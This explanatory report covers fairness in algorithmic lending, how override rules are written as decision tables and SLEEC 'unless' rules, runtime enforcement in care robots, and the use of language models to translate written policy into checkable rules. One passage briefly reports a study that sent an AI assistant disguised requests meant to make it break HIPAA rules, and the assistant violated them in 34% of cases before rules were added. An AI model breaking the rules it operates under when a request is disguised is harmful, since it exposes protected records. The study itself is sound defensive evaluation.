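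Their other objection is that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unfair treatment. In the example, the bank refuses 240 people from A, of whom 80 would have repaid, and 540 from B, of whom 180 would have repaid. That is one third in both groups, so the refused applicants are equally risky on average. The bank misses a larger share of B's reliable borrowers because more of B's applicants have low scores, and every group of low-scoring applicants includes some people who would repay. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Fairness in the legal and economic sense concerns how a lender treats people at the cutoff, while an error rate also reflects everyone further away from it.

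Equal error rates can result from worse predictions. Using data on defendants awaiting trial in Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel made risk estimates for Black defendants steadily less informative. The share of harmless Black defendants above the detention cutoff fell until it matched the share for white defendants. By then the estimates for Black defendants were barely better than random, so chance, rather than how dangerous they were, would have largely determined which of them were detained.

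A lender that applies one cutoff to everyone can still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid Black customers and therefore scores people only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores will be accurate on average for both groups. The bank can then apply one cutoff to everyone and still refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many whose income and credit history would have shown that they were safe to lend to. Changing the cutoff would be a crude repair, because the bank still couldn't tell which applicants were safe. It would be better to include income and credit history in the scores.

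### When the scores understate one group

The case for one cutoff assumes that the model's risk estimates are right. Suppose the model overstates group B's risk, and only 36 of the 180 extra borrowers would default rather than 60. Lowering B's cutoff would then earn the bank $7,200. It would also treat equal risks equally, because B's lower score would mean the same risk as A's higher one.

In the Florida data, women with a risk score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a single cutoff on that score was harsher on women. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the remedy is to use gender in the risk estimate.

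Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) prove in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that if a bank systematically underestimates a disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little, and requiring equal approval rates or equal opportunity would help in more situations. They assume the underestimation and don't show that lenders actually do it.

The 2003 credit scores give the idea little support. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) applied the data on Black and white borrowers to a hypothetical lender that needs an 83% chance of repayment to break even. The lender would profit most by setting a higher cutoff for Black applicants (about 655) than for white applicants (about 600), because around those scores Black borrowers repaid less often than white borrowers with the same score.

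An accurate prediction can still perpetuate an injustice. Valdrighi and colleagues caution that both credit scores and repayment records may reflect structural inequality, but they take the records as given in their analysis. For example, if lenders charged one group higher interest, that alone could cause more of its members to default. The score would predict the risk accurately, but people would still disagree about whether lenders should hold that risk against the applicant.

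A bank can check its scores by comparing default rates for borrowers in groups A and B who scored just above the cutoff. If those in B default less often, the model is probably too pessimistic about B. If both groups default equally often, the scores mean the same thing for both, and a lower cutoff for B would need a justification other than a faulty model.

### Loans that borrowers cannot repay

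Of the 180 extra people in B who get a loan under equal opportunity, 60 default, and this damages their credit. Liu and colleagues model what happens to a group's average score after one round of lending. Repayment raises a borrower's score and default lowers it, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150, as in one of the simulations by Valdrighi and colleagues. A borrower whose chance of default is p can then expect a change of:

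75(1 − p) − 150p = 75 − 225p

This is positive only when p is below 33%. In the example, the average score in B rises by 25.5 points if the bank uses one cutoff. Under equal opportunity it rises by the same amount, because the gains of the 120 who repay cancel the losses of the 60 who default. Under equal approval rates it rises by only 16.5 points. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm, because the group still gains, but less than it would if the bank sought only profit. They call it active harm when the average falls.

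"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that a profit-maximising bank never causes active harm if its cutoff is stricter than the one borrowers need. That is the case here, since the bank accepts a default risk of up to 23% and the borrowers' cutoff is 33%. Fairness criteria can cause active or relative harm by pushing the bank to lend too much. Equal opportunity isn't always the safer choice, and it can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This reduction happens if a single cutoff already approves a larger share of reliable borrowers in that group than in the other, which is possible when risk varies widely within the disadvantaged group.

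Their proposed alternative is to maximise the improvement in the disadvantaged group's scores directly, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. With the numbers above, the bank would approve B applicants with up to a 33% chance of default, or stop at a lower chance if it reached the profit limit first. It would need a good model of how loans affect borrowers, and it would have to count the harm of a refusal, which the basic version sets at zero.

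Valdrighi and colleagues asked when the benefits of a more lenient cutoff could make up for its losses. An applicant just below the cutoff who gets a loan and repays it returns as a safer customer. One who defaults returns with a lower score, and the bank can refuse them. The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants, lowering the cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 and leaving the one for white applicants unchanged. If a repayment added 75 points to a score, then for any cutoff above about 580, some lower cutoff would have been better for the applicants or the bank, and worse for neither, once the applicants returned. The same was true above about 620 if a repayment added only 37.5 points, and above about 550 if it added 150.

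The result depended on helping one group without holding back the other. When the aim was to close the gap between the groups, the cutoff for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700, and the bank did best by ignoring fairness. The result also changed when the bank measured success by the accuracy of its decisions. In one such test, where scores could only fall, leniency made Black applicants less likely to repay but improved the bank's accuracy, because people who had defaulted became easier to refuse correctly.

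The comparison covers only the second round of lending, so it leaves out what the bank lost in the first. This hardly matters for a very small change in the cutoff, but it can for a large one. In the invented example, suppose the 120 people who repaid return with a 15% chance of default. The bank can expect to earn $105 from each, or $12,600 in all, about half of the $24,000 that the first round cost. The model also assumes that a borrower whose score has risen is as reliable as others with that score.

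### Choosing rules by their effect on welfare

Equal opportunity counts approvals, but an approval can be worth much more to one person than to another. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) argues that criteria based on predictions may miss such differences in well-being. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) measures money rather than approvals. In its artificial loan example, adjusting a model's decisions gave two groups the same average funding and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point from 83.3%. Equalized odds lowered accuracy to about 79.5% and left a funding gap of $25,384.

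In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2022) drop the comparison between protected groups, arguing that no clear principle settles which groups to protect or which rate to equalise. In their proposal, a bank sorts applicants into classes by their finances and estimates what each possible decision would be worth to the people affected. For each class, it then picks the rule that maximises a social welfare function, which combines everyone's gains and losses into one number. The bank applies that rule to new applicants in the class.

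Suppose a bank can afford to approve one more group of applicants, either people on documented parental leave or higher earners. Applicants on leave have a 20% chance of default and gain $1,500 from a loan they repay. Higher earners have a 10% chance of default and gain $1,000. A default costs any borrower $2,000. The expected benefit to borrowers is $800 per loan for applicants on leave and $700 for higher earners, so a bank that counts only this benefit would choose the applicants on leave. If it also counts its own expected profit, $40 per loan for applicants on leave and $170 for higher earners, the totals are $840 and $870, and it would choose the higher earners.

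The formula for combining people's benefits matters as much as the choice of whose benefits to count. A simple sum ignores how the benefits are distributed. The maximin function, based on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequality must help the worst off, counts only the benefit to the person who ends up with least. Other formulas fall between these two, with a parameter that sets how much extra weight to give people who are worse off. The bank still makes the moral choice, but it has to write down its assumptions, which others can then dispute.

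Chen and Hooker tested welfare functions on a German dataset of 1,000 people classed as having good or bad credit. An ordinary model approved 91% of creditworthy older people and 82% of creditworthy younger ones. When the researchers divided a fixed loan budget to maximise total benefit, older applicants got a larger share of what they had requested than younger ones. Giving fairness more weight narrowed the gap without using anyone's age group to set the target, but the budget then met a smaller share of requests overall. The test was small, and the loan requests were random numbers. The researchers also valued a default at zero for the borrower, which leaves out the damage that Liu and colleagues warn about.

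## How are override rules written so that a computer can apply them?

A human analyst can use judgement to follow an instruction such as "make allowances for parental leave". Before a computer can apply it, someone has to decide which facts on file count as parental leave, what the system should do when it finds them, and what happens when an application also meets the conditions of another rule.

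### Decision tables

The simplest override rule is an if-then sentence, such as "if the applicant is on the sanctions list, refuse". When a system has many rules, their writers often arrange them in a decision table, where each row is a rule and the columns hold its conditions and outcome. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) defines exactly what such a table means under Decision Model and Notation, a standard for writing business decisions.

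Here is a first attempt at a table for the bank in the parental-leave example, with the cutoff included as a pair of rules:

| Rule | Probability of default | Documented leave explains the lower income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% or less | Yes or no | Approve |
| 2 | Above 23% | Yes or no | Refuse |
| 3 | Above 23% | Yes | Refer |

The applicant on leave, with an estimate of 26%, matches both rule 2 and rule 3. The standard offers several ways to deal with this:

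- **First match.** The computer goes down the table and stops at the first rule that matches. Here it stops at rule 2 and refuses. It can never reach rule 3, because everyone who meets rule 3 also meets rule 2. Calvanese and colleagues call such a rule "masked". The bank can fix this by swapping the two rows.
- **Highest priority.** Each rule has a rank, and the highest-ranked match decides, wherever it stands in the table. The bank would have to rank rule 3 above rule 2.
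- **No overlaps.** No case may match more than one rule. The bank would have to change "yes or no" in rule 2 to "no". This is the standard's default.
- **Harmless overlaps only.** Several rules may match the same case if they all give the same outcome. Two knockout rules could overlap, but rules 2 and 3 could not.

Forbidding overlaps between rows lets people read each row on its own, but it makes exceptions laborious to add. If the bank adds a rule about sanctions, it has to add "not on the sanctions list" to every other row. If the computer instead applies only the first row that matches, the bank can put the new rule at the top. But then nobody can tell what a row does without reading all the rows above it, and a new row in the wrong place can disable an old one.

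A table can also have gaps. If rule 1 covered only estimates below 23%, an applicant at exactly 23% would match no rule. Calvanese and colleagues find gaps and overlaps by treating each rule as a rectangle. In their example, annual income runs along one axis and loan size along the other. Two rectangles overlap where both amounts are between 500 and 1,000, and no rectangle covers an income of 200 with a loan of 2,000. The same method works with more columns.

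A table of a thousand rules is too long to check by eye. To test their method, Calvanese and colleagues trained models to predict the credit grades of 235,629 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. They turned the models into tables of about 500 to 1,500 rules, then altered a tenth of the rules to create overlaps or gaps. Their program took at most 31 seconds to list the overlaps in a table and 18 seconds to list the gaps. For the largest table, it reported 371 sets of overlapping rules, few enough for a rule writer to work through. A second program, which imitated the output of a commercial editor, reported 62,217 sets for the same table because it listed many overlaps repeatedly.

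### SLEEC rules

People usually write a policy as an instruction followed by exceptions, and rarely as a grid. SLEEC rules keep that form. The name stands for the kinds of concern the rules are meant to cover: social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural.

Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for writing these rules in 2022. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users start from principles such as privacy and work out what the machine can sense and do. They then write a first rule, look for situations in which it would cause trouble, and add exceptions until they find no more such situations. Most of the research concerns robots. In the standard example, a care robot opens the curtains when a user asks. If the user is undressed, it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

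Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the parts of a rule:

1. A trigger, which is an event the system can detect, such as the arrival of mealtime. The rule may add a condition that must also be true.
2. A default response, often with a time limit. At mealtime, a robot tells the user within ten minutes.
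3. Any number of exception clauses, each starting with "unless". If the user is busy, the robot reminds them later instead.

An exception clause can also cancel a response without replacing it. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule that makes a firefighting drone sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, the drone flies home instead, to avoid sounding the alarm at them. If the temperature is above 35 °C, which the rule treats as a sign of fire, the rule gives no instruction.

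The parental-leave rule fits the same form. The version below adds an exception for fraud flags, which are warnings that something in the application may be false:

> When the model refuses, refuse the application,
> unless documented parental leave explains the lower income, in which case refer it,
> unless a fraud flag is unresolved, in which case refuse it.

As Calinescu and colleagues define these rules, the last exception clause that holds overrides any earlier ones, so the computer can check the clauses from last to first. If there is an unresolved fraud flag, it refuses the application. If there is no flag but leave explains the lower income, it refers the application. Otherwise, the default applies and it refuses.

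A series of "unless" clauses puts the most important rule last, while a first-match table puts it at the top. A programmer who copies the clauses into such a table in their original order will reverse their priorities.

### The second "unless"

In a rule with two exceptions, the second exception may modify the whole rule or only the first exception, and these two readings can lead to different decisions.

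Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, read "A unless B unless C" as "(A unless B) unless C", so C applies whether or not B holds. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, read it as "A unless (B unless C)", so C matters only if B also holds. They mention the other reading in a footnote.

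The choice between the two readings makes no difference for the parental-leave rule. It could affect only applicants whom the model refuses and who have a fraud flag but no documented leave, and they are refused either way, under the fraud exception or by default. The choice would matter if the bank changed the last line to "in which case send it to the fraud team". These applicants would then go to the fraud team if the last exception always counts, but would get an ordinary refusal if it counts only for people on leave.

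The difference can matter a great deal to the person concerned. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote a rule for a robot that guides patients through exercises. By default, it shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The exceptions are, in order:

- if the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them;
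- if the robot has already encouraged them, ask how they want to continue;
- if the exercises have caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

The software follows Troquard and colleagues' reading. A patient who is in pain but has done every repetition gets the next exercise, and one who has done too few gets encouragement first. If the last exception that holds always prevailed, any patient with a physical problem would get a nurse instead. The researchers intended the software's order, so that the robot wouldn't stop a session when a patient merely lacked motivation. They expect other parts of the robot's software to handle severe problems. But the paper describes the last clause as having priority, and a nurse who read only that description could easily expect the robot to call for help sooner than it does.

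One remedy is to avoid the word. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, replace "unless" with explicit if-then-else instructions. For the parental-leave rule, these would be:

> If the model approves, leave the approval in place.
> Otherwise, if no documented leave explains the lower income, refuse.
> Otherwise, if there are no unresolved fraud flags, refer.
> Otherwise, refuse.

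This version reads less naturally than the original, but it has only one meaning.

### Translating the rules into logic

In a paper at AAAI, a major AI conference, Troquard and colleagues translated SLEEC rules into classical logic. They began with what "unless" means on its own. The sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" commits the speaker only to Ana attending if she is *not* in Rome. It leaves open whether she attends if she is in Rome, because the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may still attend remotely from there.

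The words "in which case" supply the missing half. "A unless B, in which case D" means that A holds if B is false, and D holds if B is true. For a rule with default condition C₀, default action O₀ and exceptions C₁ to Cₙ with actions O₁ to Oₙ, repeated use of this definition gives:

- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- and so on, down to C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ → Oₙ

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Write M for "the model refuses", L for "documented leave explains the lower income" and F for "a fraud flag is unresolved". The parental-leave rule becomes:

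- M ∧ ¬L → refuse
- M ∧ L ∧ ¬F → refer
- M ∧ L ∧ F → refuse

Each line repeats the conditions of the lines before it, so the translation grows with the square of the original's length.

Troquard and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a given obligation follows from a set of such rules is coNP-complete, even if every condition and action is a single statement or its negation. This means no known method is fast in every case. The problem becomes tractable if all conditions are negative ("the user is not dressed") and all obligations are positive ("open the curtains"), but the researchers call such restrictions drastic.

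Applying the rules to a single loan application is easy, because the bank already knows whether each condition is true and the computer only has to go down the list. It is harder to answer questions about every possible application, such as whether two rules in a large set can ever clash. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. Software can often avoid checking them all, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

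### Checking every combination

With only three conditions, the bank can write out all eight cases. Suppose the bank had written the policy as two rules with no order between them: "if the model refuses and documented leave explains the lower income, refer" and "if the model refuses and a fraud flag is unresolved, refuse".

| Model refuses | Leave explains lower income | Fraud flag unresolved | "Unless" version | Careless draft |
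|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Refuse | **No instruction** |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refer | Refer |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse | **Refer and refuse** |
| No | No | No | Approval stands | Approval stands |
| No | No | Yes | Approval stands | Approval stands |
| No | Yes | No | Approval stands | Approval stands |
| No | Yes | Yes | Approval stands | Approval stands |

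The first row of the draft has no instruction for an ordinary refused applicant. This does no harm if the software falls back on the model's decision, but other software might leave the application pending or stop with an error. In the fourth row, an applicant on leave with a fraud flag meets both rules, which conflict, and the outcome may depend on which rule the programmer entered first.

The "unless" version has neither fault, but the table shows another problem. In two rows, the model approves an applicant with an unresolved fraud flag, and the bank lends to them. The writer considered fraud only as a reason to deny someone a referral. If the bank doesn't want to lend to anyone with an unresolved flag, it needs another rule. Feng and colleagues call a set of rules "insufficient" if a system can obey all of them and still do something undesirable. A computer can find this fault only if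 someone tells it which outcomes are undesirable.

The opposite fault is a set of rules so strict that the system can't do its job. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a care robot that calls for help when it finds someone on the floor, unless the person does not agree to the call. An unconscious person can't agree, so the robot can never call for help for the people who need it most. Applying the exception only to people who respond fixes this, but the robot then needs a way to check whether someone is responsive.

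The parental-leave rule could fail in the same way. Suppose the bank's fraud software flags any application where the stated income differs from recent payslips. It will then flag applicants who enter their usual salary while on leave. The bank will refuse them under the last exception, and will refer far fewer people than it intended. Each rule looks sensible, and nobody would notice the problem by reading the parental-leave rule alone.

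Timing can cause conflicts too. In an earlier version of the same robot's rules, a person who fell and declined help could stop the robot from calling anyone for four minutes. Another rule required it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounded just after the fall, the robot couldn't obey both rules. The researchers shortened the ban to one minute to solve this.

Feng and colleagues checked 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots and drones that look for diseased trees, and found 62 problems. Teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. The teams added a rule in 60% of the repairs, refined one in 23% and removed one in only 10%, which suggests that writers mostly go wrong by leaving something out. These figures may not be typical, because the rule writers were the researchers' colleagues. *LEGOS-SLEEC*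 (2025) describes a tool for such checks, which a bank would want to run before releasing its rules.

### Enforcing rules while a system runs

A rule has no effect until some part of the system applies it. In runtime enforcement, a separate component called the enforcer monitors the system as it runs and changes the system's behaviour when a rule requires it. The rule layer in a lending system does something similar when it replaces a refusal with a referral.

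De Sanctis and colleagues built an enforcer called SLEEC@run.time. They meant it to work in any domain, but they tested it with rules for a care robot, not for lending. The robot helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre to exercise and keep to a diet. The enforcer works in a loop:

1. A monitor collects readings, such as the room temperature, and turns them into the conditions that appear in the rules, such as "the room is too warm".
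2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs a formal model of the rules to find out which ones apply.
3. If a rule requires an action, another component translates it into tasks that the robot can carry out.
4. The robot performs these tasks in place of whatever it had planned.

Because the rules are separate from the rest of the software, the centre can change them without rebuilding the robot's control system. A bank can likewise change an override rule without retraining its model.

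The researchers wrote nine rules on topics including privacy during training, requests for medical data, and what to do if a patient is asleep at mealtime. Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed them in interviews, and the researchers revised the rules after each one. They then generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the enforcer made the correct choice in all of them.

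The enforcer took 76 milliseconds on average to respond, and at most 104. Evaluating the rules took less than two milliseconds of this, and the rest went mainly on passing messages and on the surrounding software. The researchers ran another 5,500 tests on larger, artificial rule sets, with 10 to 60 rules and up to 20 clauses per rule. Doubling the total number of clauses roughly quadrupled the evaluation time. With about 300 clauses, evaluation took around 300 milliseconds. A loan applicant wouldn't notice that delay, though it might matter for a robot that has to react quickly.

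The perfect score shows that the software applied the rules as written, but not that the rules were right, because the researchers worked out the correct answers from the same rules. Under the mealtime rule, for instance, the robot alerts a nurse about a patient at risk of dangerously low blood sugar only if the patient is also in the dreaming stage of sleep. A patient with the same risk who is awake but not ready to eat gets a reminder, and a test based on this rule would count that as correct.

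The tests also used simulated readings, so they didn't measure how often a real robot would misjudge whether someone is asleep or in pain. A lender faces the same risk of misjudgment when its records are incomplete or wrong. The researchers demonstrated only the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, and that prototype couldn't yet handle time limits such as the minute's rest.

An enforcer also cannot detect that a rule is missing. The researchers count the robot's state as ethical when no rule calls for action, provided the rules are complete. If nobody has written a rule about parental leave, the enforcer takes no action, just as it would if nothing were wrong.

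### Words that a computer can't check

The hardest part of writing a rule is often a single word. Some ambiguities are easy to fix once someone notices them. In the curtain rule, a user "tells" the robot to open the curtains and the robot "tells" the user why it won't, so Troquard and colleagues had to separate asking from saying. Other words are hard to put into a rule even when everyone knows what they mean.

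Suppose the bank's policy is to refer applicants whom the model refused "solely because" of parental leave. The computer can rerun the model with the income from before the leave. If the estimate falls from 26% to 15%, the applicant would have passed, so the drop in income made the difference. But the applicant may also have a car loan, and if the estimate without it would have been 21% even on the reduced income, which is also low enough to pass, then the loan made the difference too. Nearly every refusal depends on several facts at once, so a strict reading of "solely" would exclude almost everyone. Under a looser reading, someone has to decide which causes count.

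"Unfair" is even harder for a computer to apply, because it is a judgment rather than a fact about the application. People reach that judgment by weighing facts, and they disagree about how to weigh them and about whether, for example, it is fair to give one group a more lenient cutoff. A rule that refers "unfair refusals" for review would require the computer to settle these disagreements.

Rule writers usually replace the word with something measurable. Calinescu and colleagues call these stand-ins proxies and use, for example, a person's spoken agreement as a proxy for autonomy. The care robot's rules define "too warm" as 26 °C or more, although a comment next to the code says "above 26". The bank could replace "solely because of parental leave" with a requirement that the model's estimate be 23% or less when the model uses the earlier income.

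A stand-in can be wrong in both directions, so a precise rule may not quite match the policy's intent. The firefighting drone will treat a hot summer's day as a fire, and may miss a real fire that hasn't yet warmed the air around it. The bank's test would accept someone who doesn't plan to return to work, and reject someone whose employer had cut their hours shortly before the leave.

Some researchers try to preserve a rule's vagueness by using degrees of truth. Assadi and Inverardi express the curtain rule in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. To decide whether someone is dressed, the user gives each type of clothing a value. If a T-shirt has a value of 0.4, trousers 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, a person wearing both counts as dressed. For "highly distressed", the system combines age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature into a score between 0 and 1. In the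 worked example, the score is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

The score uses more information than a single yes-or-no test, but the robot still has to open the curtains or leave them closed, and at 0.59 they stay closed. The paper bases its 0.6 cutoff on where its categories of medium and high distress overlap, and it doesn't test the score on distressed people. Someone who has just climbed the stairs might have a raised heart rate without being upset. A lender that scored "hardship" from 0 to 1 would face the same questions as with any other cutoff.

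Rule writers can also explain a word with examples. The bank might record that a fall in income counts if it happened in the month when leave began, doesn't count if it happened three months earlier, and is doubtful if the employer also stopped overtime. Examples like these help programmers and later editors understand what the rule writers meant. A method called Ripple-Down Rules builds the rules from cases in which an expert disagreed with the system. But a computer can't apply a list of examples to a new case until someone generalises from them or trains a model to do it. If the bank trains a model, the override rule depends on another prediction, which can also be wrong.

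It may be better to leave the decision to a person. The word "explains" in the parental-leave rule is vague, so someone has to judge whether the leave explains the lower income. The bank could have the computer check only that the employer's letter gives dates for the leave and that income fell during that time. If both are true, the application goes to an analyst, who can ask about the overtime. Calinescu and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to tell when a rule has enough exceptions, and a referral lets the bank deal with some exceptions that the rule's writers didn't foresee. But the analyst sees only the applications that the computer sends, so a parent whose employer left the dates out of the letter is still refused.

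## Can override rules be generated from plain-language instructions?

A bank can use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to apply its written lending policy in two ways. It can have the model translate the policy into formal rules once, then apply those rules with ordinary software. Or it can give the model the policy along with each application and have it work out every decision from the text.

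People can check a rule translated from a plain-language policy before anyone applies for a loan, but if they miss a mistake, the software repeats it for every applicant the rule covers. A language model that reads the policy for each application may misread it for one applicant and not for the next, and people have no finished rule to inspect beforehand.

### Translating one sentence of loan policy

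Suppose the bank's policy contains this sentence:

> Refuse applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, but refer them to an analyst if documented parental leave explains the lower income.

Research systems vary, but a careful translation takes about six steps:

1. Split the policy into passages. This sentence has to stay in one piece, because the exception makes no sense without the limit.
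2. Have the language model fill in a fixed form for each passage, with fields for the condition, the outcome and any exceptions.
3. Compile the form. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, turns the form into a rule that the bank's software can run. The same form always produces the same rule.
4. Back-translate, which means turning the rule back into plain language and comparing it with the original sentence.
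5. Run the rule on test applications.
6. Have someone responsible for the policy approve the rule.

Here is the form for this sentence, filled in correctly and with a plausible mistake:

| Field | Correct | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Debt payments above 40% of income | Debt payments above 40% of income |
| Outcome | Refuse | Refuse |
| Exception | Documented parental leave explains the lower income | Parental leave explains the lower income |
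| Outcome of the exception | Refer | Refer |

The faulty version omits the word "documented" but still fits the form and compiles without an error. Its back-translation would read almost exactly like the original, so a hurried reader could easily accept it. A test application is more likely to expose the mistake. The applicant on parental leave has debt payments of 46% of income. If they don't enclose a letter from their employer, the policy requires a refusal, but the faulty rule refers them.

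This works only if the test designer starts from the policy, because someone who starts from the faulty rule has no reason to try an application without a letter.

Other mistakes call for other checks:

| Mistake | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| The form has no outcome | Compiling |
| The exception leads to approval instead of referral | Back-translation |
| The rule refuses applicants at exactly 40% | A test application at exactly 40% |
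| The rule uses income after tax, but the bank meant income before tax | Approval by someone who knows the policy |

The last mistake is the hardest to find because the income in the sentence could be before or after tax. If someone pays $1,400 a month and earns $4,000 before tax and $3,200 after, the ratio is 35% with the first income and 44% with the second. Both translations fit the sentence, but they lead to opposite decisions.

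### How much back-translation catches

In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) tested most of these steps on access control, the rules about who may see or change which records. They used 714 sentences from public documents about a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference-management system. For each sentence, a language model filled in a form recording who may, must or must not do what, to which record and under what condition.

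A grammar restricted the model's output to the required form, which cut the share of outputs that wouldn't compile from 4.5% to zero. But it did little to improve the model's interpretation of the sentences. The share of outputs that exactly matched a human annotator's version was 44.1% without the grammar and 44.5% with it.

Exact matching is a harsh test because people can write the same rule correctly in several ways. The researchers therefore also checked whether each output had the same meaning as its source sentence, without knowing which system had produced it. By that measure, 95.7% of the newer system's outputs were correct, compared with 90.2% for their earlier system, which relied on several commercial models. The researchers did this checking themselves, with help from a language model.

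For the back-translation, a template turned each rule into an English sentence. A separate call to the language model then compared this sentence with the original and judged whether the original stated the rule. People would review only the sentences that this check flagged. It flagged 75 of the 714 sentences, about a tenth, including 26 of the 31 that the model had translated incorrectly. If reviewers corrected all 26, 99.3% of the sentences would be translated correctly.

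The check did worse than its average when the model had dropped a condition, a weakness that matters for lending. Four of the 31 errors were of this kind, and the check missed three of them. A rule that has lost a condition is still worded much like the original, as the parental-leave rule is without "documented". Habib and colleagues think catching such errors requires a check that compares the conditions themselves.

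Back-translation also can't reveal that a rule is missing. In 18 of the 31 errors, the model didn't record a permission or duty as a rule, but only recorded that one thing belonged to another, for example that a list was part of the system. The researchers had added simple checks for sentences that contain words such as "must" or "may" but have produced no rule. The system caught 17 of the 18 errors, mainly because of these checks.

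The method did much better on errors that clearly change the meaning. The researchers planted 650 errors in existing rules, and the language model's comparison found 94.6% of them, including every one that swapped a permission and a prohibition. Checking only whether rules are well formed can't replace this comparison. Among planted errors that gave access to too broad a record, such as a patient's whole file instead of their ID number, the comparison caught 91% and a structural check caught 9%.

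The same language model both wrote the rules and judged them, so it could have missed its own mistakes. Using a judge from another developer made little difference. That judge found 24 of the 31 errors, and the two judges together missed four.

A bank couldn't use this form as it is, because it can't express quantities such as "40% of income". A richer form would give the language model more fields to get wrong. The software that enforces the rules can also be too limited. Habib and colleagues loaded their policies into a program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that can't check conditions, so 98 of 715 permissions would have applied all the time instead of only in the circumstances the text described. The researchers recommend leaving such permissions out, so that the program denies access until something else has checked the condition. A bank whose loan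 software has no field for an employer's letter faces the same problem, and if it leaves the exception out, it refuses everyone on leave whose ratio is above 40%.

### Whole documents instead of single sentences

Real policies run to many pages, with definitions in one place and exceptions in another. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to longer texts, including part of the EU's AI Act, the US health privacy rule HIPAA and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI. One language model extracted the rules, another checked for faults and a third made small repairs. Other steps merged duplicates and could check for contradictions between rules.

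Splitting the text into whole paragraphs worked best. Single sentences often lost a qualification from the sentence before or after, and overlapping passages produced the same rule several times.

Processing the HIPAA text with this method cost about $4 and took at most an hour. The researchers estimate that an experienced person would need six to ten hours. The method was fairly good at finding the passages that contain rules, scoring between 0.75 and 0.84 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

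It was much worse at filling in the details. When the researchers compared the fields of each rule with those that people had written, the average similarity was only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Datla and colleagues' claim that their rules closely match strong human baselines holds only for locating the rules. Part of the gap may come from differences in wording, and the human annotators also disagreed with one another about whom some rules applied to. Even so, with scores this low, a person would need to check each rule before it is used to decide loan applications.

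Automatic repair didn't solve the problem. With the stronger of two models, it raised the match score for whom a rule applies to from 0.54 to 0.66 but left the score for conditions at about 0.44. With the weaker model, the score for what the rule requires fell from 0.40 to 0.27. Typical errors included dropping or softening qualifications, mishandling exceptions within exceptions, and blurring the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". In a lending policy, that last error could turn a suggestion to analysts into an automatic refusal.

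Some policies also contain few rules that a computer could check. A language model classified 86% of the HIPAA rules as testable, but only 33% of the AI Act rules.

The researchers tested the rules' practical effect by adding three HIPAA rules to an AI assistant and sending it 60 requests, many of them disguised attempts to make it break the rules. Violations fell from 34% to 5%. But another language model judged the violations by comparing each answer with the generated rule, so an answer that followed a mistranslated rule would have counted as compliant.

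None of this work used lending policy. Public benefits policy is closer to lending policy, since it also depends on income limits and exceptions. Georgetown University's Beeck Center has experimented with translating US food-stamp and Medicaid policy into machine-readable rules. Datla and colleagues cite its report as evidence that people still need to oversee the extraction of high-stakes rules.

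### What a proof leaves open

Testing can cover only some of the possible applications, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, have a language model produce three things from a written policy:

- a specification, which states each rule precisely in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs;
- a program that checks whether a particular action obeys the rule;
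- a proof that the program and the specification always agree.

If the proof fails, the language model tries again. Once it succeeds, people don't need to read the program, only the specification.

For a loan rule, the proof would establish the first of these statements. The bank needs both:

- program(x) = specification(x), for every application x;
- specification(x) = policy(x), for every application x.

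No proof in Lean can establish that the specification matches the bank's policy, because the policy is in English and a proof can only start from exact definitions. Suppose the bank meant income before tax, but the specification defines the debt ratio by income after tax. The program will calculate the ratio after tax, the proof will succeed, and the bank will wrongly refuse an applicant whose ratio is 35% before tax and 44% after. If the specification omits the policy's word "documented", a program proved to match the specification will omit that requirement too.

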